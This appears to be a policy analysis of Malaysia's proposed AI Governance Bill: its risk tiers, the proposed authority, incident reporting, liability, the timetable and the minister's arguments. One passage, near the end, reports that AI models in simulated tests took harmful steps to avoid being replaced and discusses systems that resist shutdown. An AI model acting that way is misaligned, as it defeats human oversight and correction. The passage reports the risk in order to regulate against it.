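The ban depends on motive, so it can miss the more dangerous system. If a company carelessly releases a system that can shut down a power station but means no harm, the system falls into Tier 2 and stays legal as long as the company meets its duties. A clumsy chatbot written to cheat pensioners falls into Tier 1 and is banned, even though fraud is already a crime.

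In its response to the consultation, BSA (2026), a trade association whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon Web Services, objected to the intent test. It argued that the criminal law already covers intentional harm, whatever tool a person uses. BSA would prefer to delete the tier, but its second choice is a closed list of banned practices. The list would be better for the public because it could cover a dangerous practice whatever the motive, and businesses could check it in advance. Parliament would need to keep it up to date.

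BSA also asked for a clear statement that the ban applies to the person who misuses a general-purpose system, not its maker. Without one, a fraudster's intent could arguably put a widely used chatbot in the banned tier.

The fourth harm, a breach of written law, is broad because "written law" in Malaysia ordinarily includes regulations and by-laws as well as Acts of Parliament. Payroll software that might occasionally miscalculate overtime risks breaking employment law, so on a literal reading it is high-risk. BSA's example was a breach of the rules on how government bodies buy office supplies, which would count the same as a breach of a law that prevents injury. The definition also widens the banned tier. If breaking any law is a harm, an app built to help drivers evade parking fees is intended to cause harm and belongs in that tier.

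The office probably wants something narrower. Tier 3 refers to "material" harm, which leaves room for trivial breaches. Access Partnership's *Malaysia's proposed AI Governance Bill* (2026) lists clinical care, welfare decisions, employment and critical infrastructure among the high-risk uses the office had in mind. But a company has to follow the Act as written, and the test for Tier 2 has no minimum level of risk.

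BSA wants to remove the fourth harm or narrow it substantially. Removing it would leave a large gap, because it may be the only harm that applies when a lender's AI wrongly refuses loans or a clinic's AI leaks medical records without causing death or imprisonment. BSA would fill part of the gap by treating decisions about jobs, credit, housing, education, healthcare and insurance as high-risk. CyberPeace reported that other submissions asked for a wider list of harms. Naming the laws that count would be a reasonable compromise. The government has not said publicly which option it will choose.

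### The Central AI Authority

The proposed Authority would have three functions:

- **AI safety:** maintaining the risk framework, supervising assessments, supporting tests and setting up incident reporting.
- **Investigation and enforcement:** finding out what happened in an incident and who was involved, then issuing directions to reduce the risk. BSA's submission mentions a power to compel organisations to hand over records.
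- **AI enablement:** providing guidance, templates and training, and running or overseeing sandboxes.

For a small firm without a legal department, a good template could well matter more than the enforcement powers, as CyberPeace suggests.

Existing regulators would remain, and the Authority could appoint some of them as "sectoral leads" and delegate powers to them, provided they have enough legal authority, expertise and capacity. Bank Negara Malaysia, the central bank, is an obvious candidate for financial services. Each lead could turn the national rules into guidelines or a code for its sector.

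This arrangement uses knowledge that a new body won't have, but it could bring back the inconsistency the Bill is meant to fix. Access Partnership, a consultancy, warned that sectoral leads might impose different obligations. A company selling the same hiring software to a bank and a hospital could have to satisfy two codes. The national principles set a minimum, but the published proposals don't limit how far the codes can differ above it.

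### Incident reports and the sandbox

Developers and Deployers would have to report AI incidents. The term covers a failure, weakness, misuse, unexpected effect or near miss that causes or could cause harm. A report should describe the incident, any foreseeable harm, what the organisation did to contain and fix the problem, and the root cause where relevant. Members of the public could complain directly to the Authority, which would collect the findings in a central repository.

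Near misses are worth including because they reveal a weakness before anyone gets hurt. Gobind told Parliament on 24 November that the reports would help the government find patterns of risk and improve safeguards over time, according to Xinhua.

The proposed duty could produce too many reports. It seems to cover all three tiers, and BSA noted that the paper had neither a threshold for reporting nor a deadline. Since a possible breach of any law is a possible harm, a cautious company might report every software fault. BSA asked the government to limit compulsory reports to high-risk uses and to count the deadline only from when an organisation confirms an incident. Limiting the reports makes sense, but the second request is riskier, since an organisation could delay its report by dragging out its inquiry.

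BSA also complained that companies already report data breaches and cyberattacks to other authorities. The office had said it would build on existing reporting systems, and Gobind's November pledge to avoid overlap fits with that. But neither the office nor Gobind has promised that one report would satisfy every applicable law, as BSA wants.

The sandbox would let a company test AI under supervision, in conditions close to real use, before all the rules apply. The Authority could run a single sandbox or rely on sector regulators' existing ones. It's unclear which requirements a participant could skip, or who would be responsible if a test injured someone.

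### Example: a hospital and a missed emergency

Suppose a private hospital in Ipoh licenses a triage model, which sorts emergency patients by urgency, from a foreign company that runs it on its own servers abroad. The hospital adjusts the model using its own patient records and connects it to the admissions system. One night the model marks a woman with unusual heart attack symptoms as non-urgent. She waits three hours and suffers permanent heart damage.

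**Scope.** The Bill applies because the hospital is established in Malaysia and uses the system there. The location of the servers makes no difference.

The foreign company is a Developer because it trained the model. The hospital is a Developer too because it adapted the model and integrated it into another system. A contractor that did the integration would be a third Developer. The hospital is also the Deployer because it decided to use the model on real patients.

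**Tier.** Nobody intended harm, but a wrong ranking can kill someone. The system is in Tier 2.

**Duties.** Before using the model, the hospital should assess its risks and put controls in place. That could mean testing it on local patients, having a nurse check its rankings and tracking how often it misses serious cases. The foreign company would have duties for the parts it controls, such as documenting the model's known weaknesses.

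The hospital should report the missed emergency, explaining the injury, what it did to protect other patients and, once known, the cause. The company is a Developer, so it may have to report too. The report might go through the Health Ministry if that ministry becomes a sectoral lead with its own reporting system. If a nurse had noticed the mistake in time, the hospital would still have had a near miss to report.

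BSA would change the definition of Developer because the four kinds of developer differ in how much they know and control. Under its definition, the foreign company would remain a Developer because it designed the model for a high-risk job. But if the hospital had turned an ordinary chatbot into a triage tool, the hospital alone would be responsible for managing that risk. That seems fair if the chatbot's maker warned against medical use, but less fair if its salespeople suggested it.

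The proposals don't cover the patient's claim for compensation. The Medical Protection Society, which supports more than 4,000 healthcare professionals in Malaysia, welcomed the Bill in *Proposed AI Governance Bill a vital step* but criticised this omission. It wants developers, deployers and users to share liability, so that a doctor does not automatically carry all the blame for a defective system. The society has an interest in protecting doctors, but its point is sound because a doctor usually can't inspect the model and a patient would struggle to prove which party caused the error.

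In June, before the consultation, Gobind said that responsibility must rest with the people and organisations that develop, provide, operate or use AI, because AI has no legal personality, according to Bernama's *AI Governance Bill To Ensure Human, Organisational Accountability* (2026). That principle doesn't settle how to divide liability among the company, the hospital and the doctor.

### Other responses

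The foreign company in the example might have no office or assets in Malaysia. CyberPeace reported that the Malaysian law firm Edwin Lee & Partners asked for a system of international cooperation to deal with such Developers. Without one, the Authority could order the hospital to stop using the model but might be unable to get the company's test records.

Where the Authority can obtain records, BSA asked for source code and model weights (the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves) to be kept legally confidential and not routinely disclosed. Confidentiality is easy to justify, but a complete exemption would not be, because investigators may sometimes need to examine the model itself.

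BSA also asked for a second consultation on the text of the Bill and for 12 to 18 months to comply after the detailed rules come out. A second consultation would help everyone, because the July proposals leave so much to later rules.

Civil society's view of the proposals is harder to establish. Sinar Project's *Leading Regional AI Governance* (2025), published eight months before the consultation, called for AI that represents Malaysia's diverse society and protects fundamental rights. By that standard, dropping fairness and inclusiveness as separate principles is a step back.

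### What the proposals leave open

**Penalties.** The published summaries of the paper contain no fines or prison terms. Some law firms asked for tougher penalty ranges, according to CyberPeace. Gobind had said in February that the authorities could act over negligence where people misuse AI for fraud or to threaten national security, Bernama reported, but he gave no amounts. A maximum fine of RM100,000 would deter a large technology company much less than one set as a share of its revenue.

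**General-purpose models.** A model that can write emails, code and medical advice has no single level of risk. The office proposed letting the Authority set requirements for a whole class of AI systems based on what they can do, with the Developer mainly responsible. This could lead to rules for the most powerful models. BSA opposes the proposal because many uses of the same model are harmless. BSA's approach works for a badly chosen use, such as the chatbot in the hospital, but is weaker against a dangerous ability present in every copy of a model.

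In February, Anwar told Parliament that the Bill would address the use of copyrighted works to train AI, according to Twentytwo13's *Existing Copyright Act to be enforced alongside new AI Governance Bill* (2026). His deputy digital minister, Wilson Ugak Kumbong, had said that risk assessments, transparency rules and audits would help deal with unlicensed training data, The Sun Daily's *AI governance bill mandates risk management and accountability* (2026) reported. He added that the national intellectual property agency would continue to handle enforcement under existing law, according to Newswav's *AI Governance Bill mandates risk management, accountability*.

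The July proposals have no separate rule on copyright. The data principle requires data to be properly sourced, and a breach of the Copyright Act would contravene a written law. Training a model on pirated novels could therefore make the model high-risk, though this seems unintended. A novelist would still have to rely on the Copyright Act for payment.

It is still undecided whether AI Malaysia will become the Central AI Authority. The company already exists, but its main job is to promote AI use, and as the Authority it would also investigate the businesses it had encouraged. A separate statutory body would be more independent, but it would take longer to set up and would compete with AI Malaysia for the same few specialists.

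## How has Gobind Singh Deo argued for the law, and when is it due?

Gobind expects to introduce the AI Governance Bill in Parliament in early 2027. His original target was the second half of 2026. On 24 November 2026, he was still describing the Bill to MPs as a future law.

Gobind makes two main arguments for the law. The first is that existing laws mostly deal with people who have already misused AI, so Malaysia also needs rules that make the systems safer from the start. The second is that the people and organisations behind a machine must bear responsibility because the machine can't. Since the consultation closed in July, he and his ministry have also made promises about children's chatbots, AI companions and systems that resist shutdown. Some of these promises go beyond the Consultation Paper.

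### The timetable

When the National AI Office opened in December 2024, its tasks included drafting AI laws, but the government had not yet decided how far it needed a new law. In July 2025 Gobind hoped to bring legislation to Parliament by the second half of 2026, as Ramlan reported in *Govt to table AI regulatory framework by second half next year* (2025). He was still waiting for a report, after which the Cabinet would choose between legislation, regulations and "mere standards". By 8 October 2025 the government was drafting a law, according to The Star's *Government drafting AI law to govern responsible use, says Gobind* (2025).

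On 24 November 2025 MPs heard that drafting of the bill was nearly complete, according to The Star's *Bill to regulate AI risks nearly complete, says Gobind* (2025). But The Sun Daily's *AI legislative framework to be presented in June 2026* (2025) reported from the same sitting that a framework would go to the Cabinet the following June and that the government still needed input from industry. Both reports could be true if an early draft existed, but "nearly complete" was far too optimistic.

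Four months later, MyDIGITAL Corporation was looking for a consultant to help develop the Bill. MyDIGITAL Corporation's *Request for Proposal (RFP): The Development of the AI Governance Bill* gave firms until 27 March 2026 to register and until 14 April to submit proposals. The winner would:

- review existing Malaysian laws for gaps and compare foreign ones;
- help the ministry and the official drafters prepare the text;
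- plan and run the consultation;
- study whether the rules would work in practice.

The consultant also had to bring in a law firm. A small office can reasonably buy expertise in a new field, but these tasks cover nearly all the work of making a law. The Consultation Paper came out less than three months after the deadline for proposals.

In February 2026 Gobind told Parliament to expect the Bill that year, according to Free Malaysia Today's *AI Governance Bill to be tabled in Parliament this year* (2026). On 10 September, with less than three weeks left in the quarter, he gave the date as "this quarter or by the first quarter of next year at the latest", in the wording of The Star's *AI Governance Bill expected to be tabled in Parliament by Q1 2027* (2026). On 5 October The Star reported that he expected to table it early in 2027.

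Communications Minister Fahmi Fadzil gave the closest thing to a public explanation for the date change, before the date moved. He said in July that the government would table the Bill once it had finished its talks with ministries, agencies and the Cabinet, as Haizan reported in *Kerajaan Bakal Bentang RUU AI, Fahmi Mahu Teknologi Berkembang Tanpa Jejas Keselamatan* (2026). Fahmi wanted to follow the approach the government had used for the Online Safety Act 2025, which also went through several committees.

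The short timetable probably explains the rest of the delay. The consultation closed on 31 July, which left five months to read the responses, settle disputed definitions, write the clauses and win Cabinet approval. If Gobind meets his new deadline, the Bill will be at most three months later than he first hoped. That delay would be shorter than the Action Plan's, and reasonable if the ministry uses the time to fix the definition of harm.

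After the Bill is tabled, both houses must pass it, the King must assent, and the ministry must write the detailed rules. A special select committee of MPs may also examine it closely, since Malay Mail (2026) mentioned one in February as a way to avoid overlooking any issue. Malaysia must hold its next general election by early 2028. If Parliament dissolves before passing the Bill, the process has to start again, so a further delay of a few months could matter much more than this one.

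### "Preventive layer"

Gobind gave his fullest public argument for the law on 22 June 2026. Wong Shu Qi, an MP from his own coalition, asked whether the Bill would explicitly cover AI-made child sexual abuse material, impersonation and intimate images shared without consent.

He answered that all of these already fall under existing laws, and that using AI to make the material is no defence. The Star's *Proposed AI Governance Bill to curb deepfakes and synthetic content, says Gobind* (2026) lists the three he named:

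- the Sexual Offences Against Children Act 2017;
- the Online Safety Act 2025, which gives online platforms duties to deal with harmful content;
- the Communications and Multimedia Act 1998, which covers the misuse of phone and internet networks.

He sees a gap earlier in the process, since a system can become dangerous through its design, training data, weak security or lack of human oversight long before anyone posts a fake video. The Bill would add a "preventive layer" by giving duties to the organisations that make those choices.

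Suppose a student uses an app to put a classmate's face on a naked body. The police can already pursue the student. But if the company behind the app included no filter and ignored complaints, the authorities have less basis for acting against it, because existing laws were written for content and platforms. Under the Bill, the company should have considered this misuse and taken steps to prevent it before releasing the app.

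It's sensible to fill that gap, but a preventive law works best on companies that the authorities can find. No provider monitors someone who downloads a free image model and runs it on a home computer, so the criminal law remains the victim's main protection.

The government is also amending the data protection law to cover automated decisions and profiling, and reviewing the Evidence Act 1950 and the Contracts Act 1950. The National Cyber Security Agency drafted a Cybercrime Bill to replace the Computer Crimes Act 1997, with offences for digital identity theft and malicious deepfakes. The Bill had its first reading in June 2026, The Star reported, so new penalties for making malicious deepfakes may take effect well before new duties for AI companies.

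Courts also need to know whether a video is fake. CyberSecurity Malaysia and Universiti Kebangsaan Malaysia are building an AI tool to check images and videos for criminal investigations. The Star reported that they would finish it in late 2026. The communications regulator was studying whether to require labels on AI-generated content.

Gobind has changed how he describes the AI Governance Bill's treatment of deepfakes. In February he said a strong legal framework was essential for regulating AI-generated content, according to Free Malaysia Today. On 24 June he said the government did not intend to regulate AI output directly, Bernama reported. In October he said the Bill would give special attention to impersonation and to false information that is hard to detect.

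These statements are consistent if the Bill regulates the systems that produce deepfakes and leaves the deepfakes themselves to other laws. But a voter who heard only the first or last statement could reasonably expect a ban on deepfakes, whereas the Consultation Paper mostly proposes risk management.

### Who answers for a machine's decision

Gobind's second argument starts from the fact that AI has no legal personality, meaning it can't hold rights and duties in its own name as a company can. Someone else therefore has to answer for the harm it causes.

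He has also questioned whether that will be enough in future. At a legal conference in April 2026, he said responsibility must stay with humans but warned that autonomous systems complicate liability, as Galvez reported in *Malaysia digital minister weighs AI legal personality, stresses human accountability* (2026). In May, he suggested that the law might eventually need to recognise a "tech personality" for autonomous systems that take part in decisions, according to The Star's *Aiming for AI accountability* (2026). By late June, he was placing responsibility firmly on people and organisations.

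The June position is safer. A victim could sue an AI system that had legal personality, but the system would have no money unless somebody gave it some, and its maker could use it to avoid liability. Gobind hasn't proposed anything like that. His "tech personality" seems to be a loose idea about the future, and he doesn't use it to argue for the Bill.

In May, Gobind said harm might come "from a chain of interactions over time". In June he told MPs that a safe system can become risky when someone modifies it, connects it to other systems or uses it on different people, Bernama reported. That is a good reason to give duties to everyone who changes or uses a system, from its development to its withdrawal. Prime Minister Anwar made the same case in February, when he told MPs that no law had yet fully covered the whole life of an AI system, according to Malay Mail.

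In January, Gobind's deputy, Wilson Ugak Kumbong, went further and promised that the Bill would create a "statutory duty of care" for those who develop and implement AI, according to Bernama's *AI Governance Bill To Introduce Statutory Duty Of Care For Implementing Parties* (2026). In ordinary negligence law, a duty of care is an obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harming others, and a person injured by a breach can claim compensation. An Act that creates such a duty can also let injured people claim compensation, or it can leave enforcement to a regulator.

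The Consultation Paper's general duty, to have "due regard" to five principles, could be much weaker. Wilson also said in January that existing laws would deal with AI's negative effects, so he may never have meant to give victims a new right to sue. His phrase still sounds like a promise to victims, and the ministry should say whether it stands.

Khoo Poay Tiong, another government MP, has raised this point twice. In January he asked how the law would handle intent and legal capacity, and in June he asked whether it would give the public clear legal assurance. The ministers discussed principles and research in their answers but did not say who would pay an injured person.

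### Promises made after the consultation

The Star and The Star reported the first two promises below. The third comes from Astro Awani and the fourth from Xinhua.

| Date in 2026 | Promise | Is it in the Consultation Paper? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 October | Stricter safety controls, testing and human oversight for high-risk AI | Mostly, but compulsory testing would be new |
| 6 October | Regular risk assessments and content filters in chatbots and apps aimed at children | Risk assessment is there for high-risk systems; the rule for children's products is new |
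| 28 October | Action on systems that defy instructions or avoid shutdown | Human control and oversight are there; nothing specific on shutdown |
| 24 November | Crisis protocols and mandatory responses, including for AI companions | Incident reporting is there; the protocols are new |

**Testing.** Baker McKenzie (2026) lists internal controls and human oversight among the paper's duties for high-risk systems, but no separate duty to test. The Central AI Authority would support testing, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' (2026) summary. A company can hardly assess a risky system without testing it, so the practical question is whether the test must be independent. In June Gobind told MPs that the government could "assess and scrutinise" products before their release, Bernama reported. An official check on every product would go well beyond the paper, and MY-AISafe is far from ready to do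 this.

The ministry's promise on children's chatbots is clear, but it doesn't fit easily into the proposed risk tiers. A child who grows dependent on a chatbot may not have suffered a bodily injury, and the company may not have broken any law. The product could therefore count as low-risk, and so would not need the assessments that are compulsory for high-risk systems. The simplest solution is to classify products for children as high-risk, whatever harm they have caused so far.

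**Systems that resist control.** Gobind told the Dewan Rakyat on 28 October that the government knew of the risk that autonomous systems might act against human instructions and avoid shutdown, "as reported by Anthropic". Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has published tests in which AI models in simulated workplaces took harmful steps to avoid being replaced. Digital ministers rarely raise this risk in a budget debate, and Gobind deserves credit for taking it seriously.

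He gave no rule to deal with it. The paper's principle of meaningful human control is a sound starting point, and its proposal for requirements on whole classes of AI could reach the most capable models. But many of those models come from American and Chinese companies, and Malaysia has little say in how those companies train them. It has more control over how Malaysian organisations use them. For example, the law could require a bank to be able to cut an AI agent off from customers' accounts at once, and to rehearse doing it.

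A crisis protocol for AI companions sets out what a company must do when a user is in danger. If a fourteen-year-old tells a companion app that she wants to die, the app might have to stop the role play, show a helpline number and alert a trained person. Gobind hasn't published any such details. He said that patterns of risk found by monitoring each sector would determine the mechanisms, which could mean a long wait if the monitoring depends on incident reports under an Act that does not exist yet. The danger of a chatbot mishandling a suicidal child is clear enough to justify a basic rule from the first day.

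On 30 September, Gobind also said that Malaysia was building "dedicated enforcement agencies" to keep up with AI, including smart glasses, according to The Star's *Ramping up regulations on AI tech* (2026). But the Consultation Paper proposes a single new authority, supported by existing regulators. He may also have had in mind the planned Data Commission, which he described in February as an independent regulatory body.

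### Promoting AI and restraining it

Gobind is responsible for both promoting and controlling AI, and he often does both on the same day. On 22 June, the day of his "preventive layer" answer, he also said that Malaysia was preparing to make full use of AI within 60 months, according to Winarno in *Malaysia bina ekosistem AI secara menyeluruh dalam tempoh 60 bulan* (2026). That day he also launched an Accenture report on AI adoption in Malaysia's financial sector.

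In October 2025, Gobind argued that regulation based on law protects cybersecurity while "maintaining public and investor confidence", The Star reported. The argument has some merit. A hospital may be more willing to buy a diagnostic system if the law makes the seller document the system's weaknesses, and an honest seller gains when careless competitors have to meet the same standard.

Gobind has been slower to admit the limits of this argument. In November 2025 he told MPs that "we do not want laws that limit innovation", according to The Sun Daily, but any useful safety law limits some innovation. Compulsory tests delay products, and content filters stop companion apps from offering things that some users would pay for. By the autumn of 2026 he was talking much more about danger, but he still hadn't said which profitable uses of AI he would be willing to give up.

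The choice is more direct on data sovereignty, a country's control over its own data. In June the opposition MP Wan Ahmad Fayhsal Wan Ahmad Kamal asked whether the Bill would put full emphasis on AI sovereignty. In Bernama's report, Gobind talked about safe models and stronger laws but gave no direct yes or no.

He was clearer on 28 October, when he told MPs to take a "pragmatic and strategic" view of data sovereignty. Astro Awani reported that he wanted control to be in proportion to the risk and the national interest, while Malaysia stayed open to trade and cross-border cooperation. Under that approach, the government might keep defence records on the planned sovereign AI cloud while a furniture exporter went on using an American chatbot for customer emails.

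That is a better policy than keeping all data in Malaysia, which would cut many local businesses off from the best models. But most of the difficult cases, such as hospital scans and bank records, lie between those two, and he has not said where they would go.
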